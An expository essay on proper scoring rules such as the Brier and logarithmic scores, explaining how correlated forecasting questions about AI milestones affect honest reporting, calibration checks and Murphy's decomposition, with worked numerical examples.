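# Incentives of proper scoring rules when forecasting questions are correlated and outcomes are few

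## What does a proper scoring rule reward?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by assigning it a number based on the stated probability and whether the event happened. The rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting anything other than the probability they actually believe. Meteorologists developed such rules to check weather forecasts. Economists use them in experiments to learn what people believe, and forecasting websites use them to rank their users.

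The guarantee covers one forecast at a time, but most people who rely on it are grading a batch. It is hard to apply to a batch of questions about what AI systems will be able to do by next year, because the release of a single model may settle half of them on the same day. How much of the guarantee still holds for such a batch depends on exactly what is guaranteed for a single forecast.

A binary question has two possible answers, yes and no, such as "Will any AI system score at least 90% on benchmark A by 31 December?", where a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. A probability forecast is a number r between 0 and 1, the forecaster's stated chance of yes. The resolution is the official answer, which the organisers announce once the outcome is known. We write x = 1 for yes and x = 0 for no. The forecaster also has a private belief, q, about the chance of yes, which may differ from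 r.

### A rule that pays for exaggeration

The first scoring rule most people think of is the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who gave yes an 80% chance scores 0.8 after a yes and 0.2 after a no. This looks fair because a forecast closer to the outcome always scores higher.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a website that collects and scores public forecasts, uses a die to show what goes wrong. The question is whether a fair die will land on six, so an honest forecaster believes 1/6. Reporting 1/6 earns 0.72 on average. Reporting 5% earns 0.80, and reporting 0 earns 0.83, the most anyone can get. In general the expected payment is

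q·r + (1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)·r

which is a straight line in r. A sloping line has its highest point at one end, so anyone with a belief above one half does best to report 1, and anyone with a belief below one half does best to report 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the same rule fails for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature, where it pays forecasters to pile too much probability onto the values they think likeliest.

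Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had this sort of behaviour in mind when he proposed his own score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that a forecaster under a bad verification scheme ends up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

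The Brier score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, (r − x)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which gives exactly twice the modern figure.)

To see that the score is proper, take a forecaster who believes q and reports r. With probability q the answer is yes and the score is (1 − r)²; with probability 1 − q it is no and the score is r². The expected score is therefore

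q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report appears only in the first term, which is zero when r = q and positive everywhere else. The honest report is therefore the unique best one, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. On the die question, the honest report has an expected score of 0.139, against 0.153 for a report of 5% and 0.167 for a report of 0, so the exaggeration that improved the expected score under the naive rule now worsens it.

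The second term, q(1 − q), measures the forecaster's uncertainty, which they can reduce by learning more but not by changing their report. Someone at 0.5 expects a score of 0.25. If a day's reading would move them to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances, they can expect a score of 0.09 after the reading. The rule therefore rewards knowledge through this term and honest reporting through the first.

The logarithmic score is ln r if the answer is yes and ln(1 − r) if it is no, with higher being better. The forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 after a yes and −1.20 after a no. The expected score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope, q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = q, and the curve bends downward throughout, so honesty is again the unique best report. The amount a forecaster expects to lose by misreporting is

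q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))

a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Both rules reward honesty, but they penalise errors differently. Under the Brier score, a report that is 0.1 too high carries an expected penalty of 0.01, whatever the forecaster believes. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the same error is about 0.02 for a forecaster who believes 0.5 and about 0.05 for one who believes 0.05. Logarithmic penalties can become very large near certainty. Metaculus points out that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the answer is yes and loses 2.3 if it is no. A forecast of 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so the site limits binary forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

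There are infinitely many other proper rules, and a construction by the statistician Leonard Savage yields them. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an elementary account. The construction starts with any smooth curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that bends upward. The score for a report r is the height of the curve's tangent at r, measured at 1 if the answer is yes and at 0 if the answer is no. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is q therefore expects a score equal to the tangent's height at q. Because the curve bends upward, every tangent lies below it except at the point of contact. The tangent drawn at q is therefore the highest one at q, so reporting q maximizes the expected score. The curve p(p − 1) produces the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) produces the logarithmic score.

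If the curve has straight stretches, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a rule might give 1 point whenever the answer the forecaster rated more likely turns out right. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.7 points from reporting 0.7, but also from reporting 0.51 or 0.99. Misreporting can't raise their expected score, but they have no incentive to report exactly 0.7.

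Brier published his score in 1950, and I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of proper scoring rules to Good and the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, while Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956. Savage's 1971 paper tied the rules to the theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery's review, whose journal version appeared in 2007, extended the characterisation of proper scoring rules to general outcome spaces. Gneiting and Raftery treat every score as a reward, so higher is better, while most recent work treats scores as penalties.

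### What the guarantee assumes

The q in the proof is the forecaster's own belief. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a system will pass benchmark A this year, while everyone who has followed the subject would say 20%. The forecaster's best report is still 0.9. They will probably score badly, and they had a reason to learn more beforehand. But a proper rule gives them no reason to report a number they don't believe.

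The guarantee also concerns only the expected score, and an exaggerated report can easily score higher than an honest one on a single question. Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who believes 80%, using a rescaled logarithmic score on which a forecast of 50% earns 0. Reporting 80% earns +68 after a yes and −132 after a no, an average of +28. Reporting 90% earns +85 or −232, an average of about +22. The exaggerated report has a lower average because it loses 100 more points after a no. But the forecaster believes a yes is 80% likely, and after a yes the exaggerated report scores higher, so a single resolution will usually not show that exaggerating is worse on average.

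Forecasters must also care only about their expected score. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) describes this as an implicit assumption of risk neutrality, meaning that a sure point is worth as much as an even chance of two points or none. A prize for first place also breaks the assumption, because a forecaster in second place may prefer a gamble to a better expected score. Finally, someone must score the question whatever the answer is. If only a yes counted, the expected Brier score would be q(1 − r)², and everyone would minimize it by reporting 1.

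The remaining assumption is that the report does not change the chance of the event, since the proof holds q fixed while r varies. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that most of the literature since Brier has taken this for granted. The assumption fails when a forecast is public and people act on it.

A prominent forecaster who reports a probability r that a laboratory will release a model this year might put pressure on the laboratory, so that the chance of a release becomes 0.2 + 0.6r. A report of 0.5 is honest, because the chance after it is 0.5, but its expected Brier score of 0.25 is the worst of any possible report in this example. Reports of 0 and 1 make the chance 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, and each has an expected score of 0.20.

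*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a report a fixed point if it still matches the expert's belief after the expert has made it, and shows that the reports with the best expected scores are generally not fixed points. In simulations of a toy setting, the error often exceeded 5 to 10%. For binary questions, if the report's influence is bounded, a designer can choose a scoring rule whose best reports are as close to fixed points as desired, but no such rule exists for questions with more than two outcomes. An ordinary user of a forecasting site probably has too little influence on AI laboratories for this to matter, but a famous forecaster, or a site whose aggregate forecast investors read, might have enough.

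### Two questions and one release

Suppose we add a second question, "Will any AI system score at least 90% on benchmark B by 31 December?" A forecaster thinks both answers depend on whether one laboratory releases its next model in time, and gives that a 60% chance. Each question has a 90% chance of a yes if the model comes out in time and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Once the forecaster knows whether the model is out, the answer to one question gives no further information about the other.

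The release is a shared driver, an unknown that affects the answers to several questions at once. The marginal probability of a yes on benchmark A is its probability averaged over everything else that is uncertain. Here it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and benchmark B has the same marginal probability. A joint forecast assigns a probability to every combination of answers.

| Answers | Joint probability with the shared release | If the answers were independent |
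|---|---|---|
| Yes on both | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Yes on A only | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Yes on B only | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| No on both | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The marginal probabilities are 0.58 in both columns, so they don't distinguish one column from the other. When two questions each have a 0.58 probability of resolving yes, the probability that both do can be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.58.

Correlation measures how far two answers move together. For two yes/no outcomes with marginal probabilities a and b, and a probability c that both are yes, it is

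(c − ab) / √(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b))

It is 0 when the answers are independent and 1 when they always agree. For the two benchmarks, it is 0.63.

If the organisers score each question separately and add the scores, the forecaster should report 0.58 twice. Sums of proper scores are proper, as Gneiting and Raftery observe, and expected values add up whether or not the outcomes are correlated. The expected total Brier score is therefore 0.487 in either column. The observed total is 0.35 after a double yes, 0.51 after a split and 0.67 after a double no. With the shared release, one of the two extreme totals occurs 82% of the time, compared with 51% if the answers were independent. Metaculus makes some allowance for this in its tournaments, typically by changing the weight of a question that is highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

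Adding proper scores or multiplying them by a positive constant keeps them proper, but dividing one score by another may not. When scores are divided, correlation between questions can damage the incentive to forecast honestly. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to that of a reference forecast, usually the long-run frequency of the event. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

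Suppose a forecaster's penalty on a single question is divided by the penalty of a reference forecast of 0.2, and the forecaster believes the probability of yes is 0.5. If the answer is no, the reference scores 0.04, and dividing by that multiplies the forecaster's penalty by 25. If the answer is yes, the reference scores 0.64, which multiplies the penalty by only about 1.6. Because errors are penalized much more heavily after a no, the forecaster's best report is about 0.06.

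Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. On a hundred independent questions with these same numbers, the best report is about 0.496, which is practically the same as 0.5. But if a shared driver gave all hundred questions the same answer, the reference's average score would again be either 0.04 or 0.64, and the best report on every question would be 0.06.

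## Do scores over repeated forecasts elicit true frequencies?

Proper scoring rules are proven only to reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but people often describe them as if they rewarded reporting the true probabilities. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026), a machine-learning paper, gives the usual account, in which a model gets the best expected score only when its probabilities match the true distribution of the data, so training it to minimise its average score pushes it towards that distribution. Applied to forecasting, this suggests that someone who answers enough questions under the Brier score will do best by reporting how often such events happen.

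The suggestion combines three claims that rest on different assumptions:

- Honest reports give the best expected total score. This holds however strongly the questions are correlated.
- The constant report that would have scored best in hindsight equals the observed frequency, meaning the share of questions that resolved yes. This is algebra, and it holds for any set of answers.
- The observed frequency approaches the probability as questions accumulate. This needs many outcomes, and the outcomes must be independent or only weakly dependent.

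When one factor determines the outcomes of most AI questions in a batch, the observed frequency can stay far from the probability no matter how many questions the batch contains.

### Correlation leaves the expected total unchanged

The expected total Brier score for the two benchmark questions was 0.487 whether a shared release drove both answers or the answers were independent, because the expected penalty on each question depends only on its marginal probability, which was 0.58 in both cases.

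The same reasoning works for any number of questions. If the forecaster believes q₁, q₂, … and reports r₁, r₂, …, the expected total Brier score is

Σ(rᵢ − qᵢ)² + Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

Only the first sum depends on the reports, and it is zero when every report is honest and positive otherwise. This holds for any number of questions, whether or not they are independent.

A matching result holds for the organiser of a contest. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) assume in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* that the outcomes follow some actual joint distribution, which the forecasters may not know. Apart from a constant that is the same for everyone, a forecaster's expected score then depends only on the average squared distance between their reports and the actual marginal probabilities. The forecaster whose reports are closest by this measure therefore has the best expected score,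 even on heavily correlated questions.

Both statements are about averages over all possible outcomes, but an evaluator looking back at a year of forecasts has only the outcomes that occurred.

### The best constant report in hindsight

Suppose a forecaster gave the same report r to every question in a batch, and a fraction f of the questions resolved yes. The average Brier score is

f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = (r − f)² + f(1 − f)

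This is the formula for the expected score on a single question, with the observed frequency f in place of the belief q. The best constant report was therefore f, with an average score of f(1 − f). If nine of ten questions resolved yes, the best constant report was 0.9, which would have scored 0.09; if only two did, it was 0.2, which would have scored 0.16. The same substitution works for any proper rule, because a constant report's average score over the batch equals its expected score for someone who believes f.

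This derivation uses no probabilities, so the result holds whether the answers were independent, all determined by one model release, or made up. Forecasters also can't use it as advice, because nobody knows f when the forecasts are due. If we could choose a separate report for each question in hindsight, the best reports would be 1 for every yes and 0 for every no, so the best score in hindsight is a poor standard of honesty.

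Training a model on past questions similarly searches for the probabilities that would have scored best on the answers in the data. If the model can give only one probability for all the questions, the best one is f. Whether f is also a good forecast for the next batch depends on how the answers came about.

### When does the observed frequency approach the probability?

Suppose each of n independent questions has the same probability p of resolving yes. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the observed frequency f is within any fixed positive distance of p approaches 1 as n grows.

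The reason lies in how variances add up. A single answer, coded as 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent answers add, so the number of yeses has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of yeses by n to get the frequency divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the frequency and the probability:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

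At a probability of 0.7, the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.10 for 20 questions and 0.02 for 500. The observed frequency falls within two standard errors of the probability about 95% of the time, so between 0.50 and 0.90 for 20 questions and between 0.66 and 0.74 for 500. Luck can therefore affect the results of a short list a lot, even under ideal conditions. A forecaster who correctly says 70% on 20 independent questions will see 11 or fewer resolve yes about 11% of the time.

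If the questions have different probabilities, the frequency of yeses approaches the average of those probabilities. A hundred questions at 0.7 will produce about 70 yeses, and so will fifty at 0.5 and fifty at 0.9. Even with many independent outcomes, you can't tell from the frequency what the probability of any particular question was.

We used independence when we added the variances. For correlated answers, we must also add the covariance of every pair, which is the probability that both resolve yes minus the product of their marginal probabilities. The variance of the frequency becomes

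p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance between pairs)

Adding questions shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second shrinks towards zero only if the average covariance does. If the questions share a probability p, the frequency converges on p exactly when the average covariance goes to zero as the list grows, so dependence between questions is acceptable if it is weak in this sense.

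In one toy case from Frongillo and colleagues, the questions come in separate blocks, and all the questions in a block get the same answer. Five hundred questions in blocks of five then give as much information as 100 independent ones. At a probability of 0.7, the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.046, compared with 0.020 for 500 independent questions, but adding more blocks still reduces it. In their other case, every question gets the same answer, so the frequency is either 0 or 1 no matter how many questions there are.

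U.S. presidential elections are a real case somewhere in between. A forecaster can give a probability for every state, but Grimmer, Knox and Westwood point out that the states add few effective observations, partly because the forecasts across states are correlated. Elections are also four years apart, so observations accumulate slowly.

### Calibration and Murphy's decomposition

Most forecasters vary their reports from question to question, so evaluators usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare the forecasts in each bin with the share of those questions that resolved yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the standard definition of calibration: among the questions where the forecaster reported a probability close to p, the share that resolved yes should be close to p.

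Good calibration takes little knowledge. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50% every evening is perfectly calibrated, and so is one with a crystal ball who always says 0 or 100% and is always right. The Brier score separates them, and a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how. If bin k contains Nₖ forecasts that all have the same value rₖ, and a fraction fₖ of them resolve yes, then the average Brier score over all N forecasts is

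(1/N)ΣNₖ(rₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N)ΣNₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

Meteorologists call the first term reliability, the second resolution and the third uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite its name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated the questions that were likely to resolve yes from those that weren't, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the answers.

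MacKay proves the formula by expanding the squares, but it also follows from the hindsight calculation above. The report is constant within a bin, so the bin's average score is (rₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaged over the bins, the first term gives reliability, and the second gives f(1 − f) minus the variance of the bin frequencies around f, which is uncertainty minus resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition from the Brier score to proper scores in general.

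An example from Paleka and colleagues shows how far calibration and usefulness can come apart. A hundred cardinals are about to elect one of their number pope, and there is a question about each of them. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecaster has worse calibration, since 20% of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did. Murphy's formula gives the following breakdown:

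| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0099 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 |

The second forecaster has the better Brier score because their extra resolution outweighs their calibration error. The first forecaster could not have failed the calibration test, because exactly one cardinal becomes pope and so exactly 1% of the questions must resolve yes. The negative covariances between these questions remove all random variation from the frequency. Frequencies become erratic only when dependence pushes answers in the same direction.

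Evaluators sometimes correct poor calibration after the fact. If a forecaster's 70% forecasts have come true 60% of the time, evaluators can treat future 70% forecasts as 60%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that such statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution.

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* finds that the decomposition, when computed from a finite record, gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. For example, someone who correctly says 70% on 20 independent questions still has an expected reliability term of 0.21/20 = 0.0105, because the observed frequency can differ from 0.7 by chance. An evaluator who treats this 0.0105 as an error that recalibration could fix is fitting noise. With 500 independent questions, the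 expected term is only 0.0004, so the problem largely goes away.

### What could the true frequency of a one-off event be?

The question "Will any AI system score at least 90% on benchmark A by 31 December?" will resolve only once. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that such events have no repetitions to average over, so we cannot directly measure an individual probability. Whether a "true frequency" exists here depends on how one interprets probability, and Dawid's survey covers the main interpretations.

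On the frequency view, a probability is the value that a relative frequency would approach over endless trials under identical conditions. This definition is easier to apply to coins than to benchmarks, because nobody can rerun the year. The usual substitute is to count the frequency in a reference class, a group of similar events. But benchmark A belongs to many such groups. Suppose 20% of all benchmarks reach a 90% score within a year, as do 35% of mathematics benchmarks and 60% of benchmarks on which the best system already scores 75%. If benchmark A is in all three groups, the counts alone don't determine which figure is its probability.

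Dawid describes the same problem with a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. To estimate his chance of failing, we could use his failure rate across his other exams or the failure rate of other students in statistics. Both are sensible guides, but they will usually differ. The more we use of what we know about Karl, the narrower the group becomes, until it contains only him. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects on related grounds to a common reading of calibration scores. It is a familiar fallacy to assume that a statistic about a group is relevant to one person's probability just because that person belongs to the group.

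On the personal or subjective view, a probability describes the odds at which someone would bet, given what they know. A forecaster's 48% is then a fact about the forecaster, and two well-informed people can hold different figures without either having made a mistake. There is no unknown true probability for the forecaster to aim at. A proper scoring rule has done its whole job once it has drawn out the 48%. (Some philosophers hold that single events have objective chances of their own, but Dawid notes that they offer little guidance on how to find the value of one, except by looking at frequencies.)

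A theorem by Bruno de Finetti connects the two views. Suppose a forecaster regards a long sequence of questions as exchangeable, meaning that the probability they give to a sequence of answers depends only on how many are yes and how many are no. They must then be certain that the observed frequency of yeses will settle to some limit. They usually don't know the limit, but if they learned it, they would treat the questions as independent, each with that limit as its probability. Until then, their probability for any one question is the average of the possible limits, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

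Sometimes no one could have discovered the limit at the start. In one of Dawid's examples, an urn contains one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour, then repeats the process indefinitely. The share of red draws converges, but the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws largely determine it. If the forecaster must give all the forecasts in advance, the right probability of red is 1/2 for every draw, yet the eventual frequency may well be 0.1 or 0.8.

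Dawid then starts from individual forecasts instead of group frequencies. Under certain conditions, forecasters must give probability 1 to their own forecasts being calibrated in the long run. Poor long-run calibration therefore discredits their probabilities, because they had ruled it out. A stricter test checks calibration on every subset of questions that one could pick out using the forecaster's information. If two forecasters with the same information both pass this test, their forecasts must eventually agree. This is about as close as a track record can come to identifying a true probability for a single event, although forecasts that pass the test are not guaranteed to exist.

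This result depends on one of two conditions. Either the answers to other questions would give the forecaster no further information about this one, or the forecaster sees each answer before making the next forecast. Correlated questions are much more likely to meet the second condition. If someone submits a batch of AI forecasts on a single day, and they all depend on the pace of progress, neither condition holds.

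### Ten questions in two worlds

Suppose a forecaster must answer ten questions about whether AI systems will reach various milestones by the end of next year. They think progress will be either fast, with probability 0.4, or slow, with probability 0.6. In the fast world each question has a 0.9 chance of resolving yes, and in the slow world a 0.2 chance. Within each world the answers are independent. The marginal probability of a yes on any question is

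0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

so an honest forecaster reports 0.48 ten times. Compare them with two others who report 0.2 every time, as if the slow world were certain, or 0.9 every time, as if the fast one were. In a world where each question has probability p, a report of r has an expected Brier score of (r − p)² + p(1 − p). For the honest report in the fast world, for instance, that is 0.42² + 0.09 = 0.266.

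| Report on every question | Expected score overall | Expected score in the fast world | Expected score in the slow world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.250 | 0.266 | 0.238 |
| 0.2 | 0.328 | 0.580 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.426 | 0.090 | 0.650 |

Honest reporting gives the best score on average, but in each world some other report does better. A report of 0.9 beats the honest report by 0.176 in the fast world but loses to it by 0.412 in the slow world, which is more likely. A report of 0.2 beats the honest report by 0.078 in the slow world but loses to it by 0.314 in the fast one. Only one world will occur, and whichever it is, the forecaster who gambled on it will probably outscore the honest one. This matters a great deal if only the best score wins a prize.

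The observed frequency also behaves differently than it would if the answers were independent. With ten independent answers, each with probability 0.48 of being yes, there would be a 65% chance of four to six yeses. In the two-world example the chance is 8%, and there are usually either at most three yeses or at least seven. The covariance between any two answers is 0.118 regardless of the number of questions, so the standard deviation of the frequency never falls below 0.34. As the list grows, the frequency tends to either 0.9 or 0.2 rather than 0.48.

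In de Finetti's terms, the questions are exchangeable, 0.9 and 0.2 are the two possible limiting frequencies, and 0.48 is the forecaster's probability-weighted average of them. A frequency near 0.48 would emerge only over many batches of questions, each with an independent draw of the pace of progress, and next year supplies only one draw.

The same pattern occurs with other numbers. Frongillo and colleagues give an example in which every question has the same probability, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. The perfect forecaster reports 1/2 on every question. If one competitor always reports 1/4 and another always reports 3/4, one of them will almost always beat the perfect forecaster on a long list. Paleka and colleagues show the pattern with the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, using a hidden coin that biases every later coin flip to either 2/3 or 1/3 heads. A forecaster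 who always reports 2/3 can expect −0.64 per flip if that guess is right and −0.87 if it is wrong, an average of −0.75. Reporting 1/2 scores −0.69 either way, which is better on average but worse than the correct guess whichever way the hidden coin lands.

Paleka and colleagues call the forecaster who reports 1/2 "calibrated" because 1/2 is the marginal probability. But their own definition compares reports with observed frequencies, and that forecaster would fail it on a long list, because the reports are all 50% while the share of heads is close to 67% or 33%. Both uses of the word are common. They agree in the long run for independent questions, so they are easy to confuse, but a shared driver makes them differ.

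Suppose the fast world occurs and exactly 90% of a long list of questions resolve yes. Murphy's decomposition splits the honest forecaster's score of 0.266 into 0.090 for uncertainty and 0.176 for reliability. The resolution term is zero because every report was the same. An evaluator would therefore see two-thirds of the score as apparent miscalibration. In the slow world, where 20% resolve yes, the reliability term is 0.078, about a third of the total.

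This would still be visible if the reports varied. Suppose half the milestones are easier, with a 0.95 chance in the fast world and 0.5 in the slow one, and half are harder, with chances of 0.8 and 0.05. The honest reports are 0.68 and 0.35. After a fast year, about 95% of the forecasts at 0.68 and 80% of those at 0.35 will have come true. After a slow year, about 50% and 5% will have. Every bin misses in the same direction, so the forecaster seems to consistently underestimate AI progress after a fast year and overestimate it after a slow one. A real bias would produce the same pattern, so a chart of one year's results can't distinguish a biased forecaster from an honest one whose questions shared a driver.

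Recalibrating on such a record can do real damage. Suppose an evaluator sees one long batch of honest 0.48 forecasts and replaces future reports of 0.48 with the frequency in that batch, which will be about 0.9 or 0.2. If the next batch depends on a new and independent driver, the corrected forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.367, against 0.250 for the uncorrected ones. (If the same driver persists into the next batch, the old answers are real evidence about it, and the forecaster should take them into account too.)

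If an evaluator wrongly assumes that the questions are independent, a longer list makes the honest forecaster look worse. On 100 questions, the evaluator would expect a frequency of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.05. After a fast year, the observed frequency would be about 0.9, more than eight standard errors away. On 10,000 questions, it would be 84 standard errors away, and the evaluator would be almost certain that the forecaster was miscalibrated, although every report was honest and 0.48 was the correct marginal probability.

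## Can updating or joint forecasts restore the reward for honesty?

The honest forecaster in the two-world example looked miscalibrated because they had to give all ten forecasts before seeing any answers. If each answer arrived before the next forecast was due, they could use the early answers to work out which world they were in.

### Learning from each answer

The forecaster starts with odds of 2 to 3 on the fast world. A yes is 4.5 times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one (0.9 against 0.2), so by Bayes' rule each yes multiplies the odds by 4.5. A no is eight times as likely in the slow world (0.8 against 0.1), so each no divides the odds by 8. One yes takes the odds to 3 to 1, which makes the fast world 75% likely, and the next forecast is

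0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725

After one no, the fast world is 7.7% likely and the next forecast is 0.254. Three yeses in a row bring the forecast to 0.889. The expected Brier score is 0.250 on the first question, 0.194 on the second and 0.171 on the third. It approaches 0.132, the expected score of someone who knew from the start which world they were in.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a general theorem about a forecaster who sees each answer before making the next forecast and whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The theorem applies to any subset of the forecasts chosen using only what the forecaster knew before each answer, such as all the forecasts near 30% or all those that followed a yes. If the subset goes on forever, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between the share of yeses in it and the average forecast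 will shrink to zero. The theorem does not assume that the answers are independent.

The reason is that each forecast already takes the past into account. Let the error on question i be eᵢ = xᵢ − rᵢ, the answer minus the forecast. The forecast is the expected value of the answer given everything seen so far, so the expected error is zero whatever the earlier errors were. This makes the errors uncorrelated even when the answers are strongly correlated. For an earlier question j, the forecaster already knows eⱼ when forecasting question i, so the expected product eᵢeⱼ is eⱼ times zero. The covariances between pairs, which kept the observed frequency from settling in a batch, all vanish. A yes/no answer has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average error over n forecasts has a variance of at most 1/(4n). (Dawid gets from there to certain convergence with a theorem about martingales, which are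 running totals whose next step always has an expected value of zero.)

The argument fails for forecasts made on a single day. The second forecast, 0.48, has an expected error of zero on that day, but its expected error becomes 0.725 − 0.48 = 0.245 if the first answer is yes. The errors of same-day forecasts are as correlated as the answers. For ten questions in the two-world example, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.36 if the forecaster answers them all at once and at most 0.16 if they update after each answer. For a thousand questions, the figures are 0.34 and at most 0.016.

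Dawid draws the same contrast with a weather forecaster, who doesn't issue a year's worth of rain forecasts on 31 December and then retire.

### What does long-run calibration prove?

Dawid found this certainty troubling, because real forecasters often seem to be miscalibrated. It also violates what the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, the principle that nothing that could happen should be given probability zero. Recalibrating the forecasts would be incoherent too. A forecaster who updates after each answer has already used their record to form the next forecast, so using the record again to correct that forecast would give the same event two different probabilities on the same information. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system and replace them if they fail badly, even though this is incoherent.

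The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, was less worried. He saw nothing unreasonable in believing that one will eventually learn everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain. He also noted that no finite run of results constrains a limit, so it was unclear what evidence should ever persuade a forecaster that they were miscalibrated. The zero expected errors partly answer this. Over 400 forecasts with feedback, a coherent forecaster must assign a probability of less than one in a thousand to an average error of 0.1 or more. If such an error occurs, they have good reason to doubt the beliefs that made it so unlikely.

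The theorem also only shows that coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated, not that they will be. Oakes (1985) constructed a world in which any given coherent forecaster would be miscalibrated. The chance of rain there is the forecast plus one half if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one minus the forecast if it is higher. It therefore rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast.

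The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 to using calibration as a standard at all. Over the long run, with feedback, calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, because each is sure of being well calibrated. Over the short run, a calibration score rewards forecasters for misreporting. Suppose someone faces ten independent questions and assigns a probability of 0.9 to five and 0.1 to the other five. If they report honestly, the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition, which measures calibration error, has an expected value of 0.018. Reporting 0.5 on all ten hides which events they think are likely, but it halves the expected error to 0.009, because chance affects the observed frequency less in one bin of ten than in two bins of five.

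*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that even long-run calibration requires no knowledge of the subject. Forecasters who choose their forecasts partly at random can make the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as they like on any sequence of events. This works even in worlds like Oakes's, because the outcome can no longer depend on the exact forecast. If a forecaster doesn't randomise, there is always some sequence on which the forecasts will be miscalibrated.

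Many sequences don't require such care. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster who has seen r yeses in n trials reports (r + 1)/(n + 2) for the next one. These forecasts are well calibrated whenever the share of yeses converges, whatever produced the answers. If a yes makes another yes more likely, an evaluator can catch the problem by checking only the trials that followed a yes, where the forecasts will be too low.

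The guarantee is also slow to take effect. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the lowest calibration error randomised strategies can guarantee in general is proportional to 1/√T after T forecasts. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many outcomes.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) reply that evaluators should test expertise with the Brier score, which rewards resolution as well as calibration. A forecaster can bring the reliability term close to zero by following a mechanical calibration procedure and ignoring what they know about the weather, but improving resolution requires sorting rainy days from dry ones. In the ten-question example, the forecaster who reports 0.5 on every question has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the honest forecaster has 0.09.

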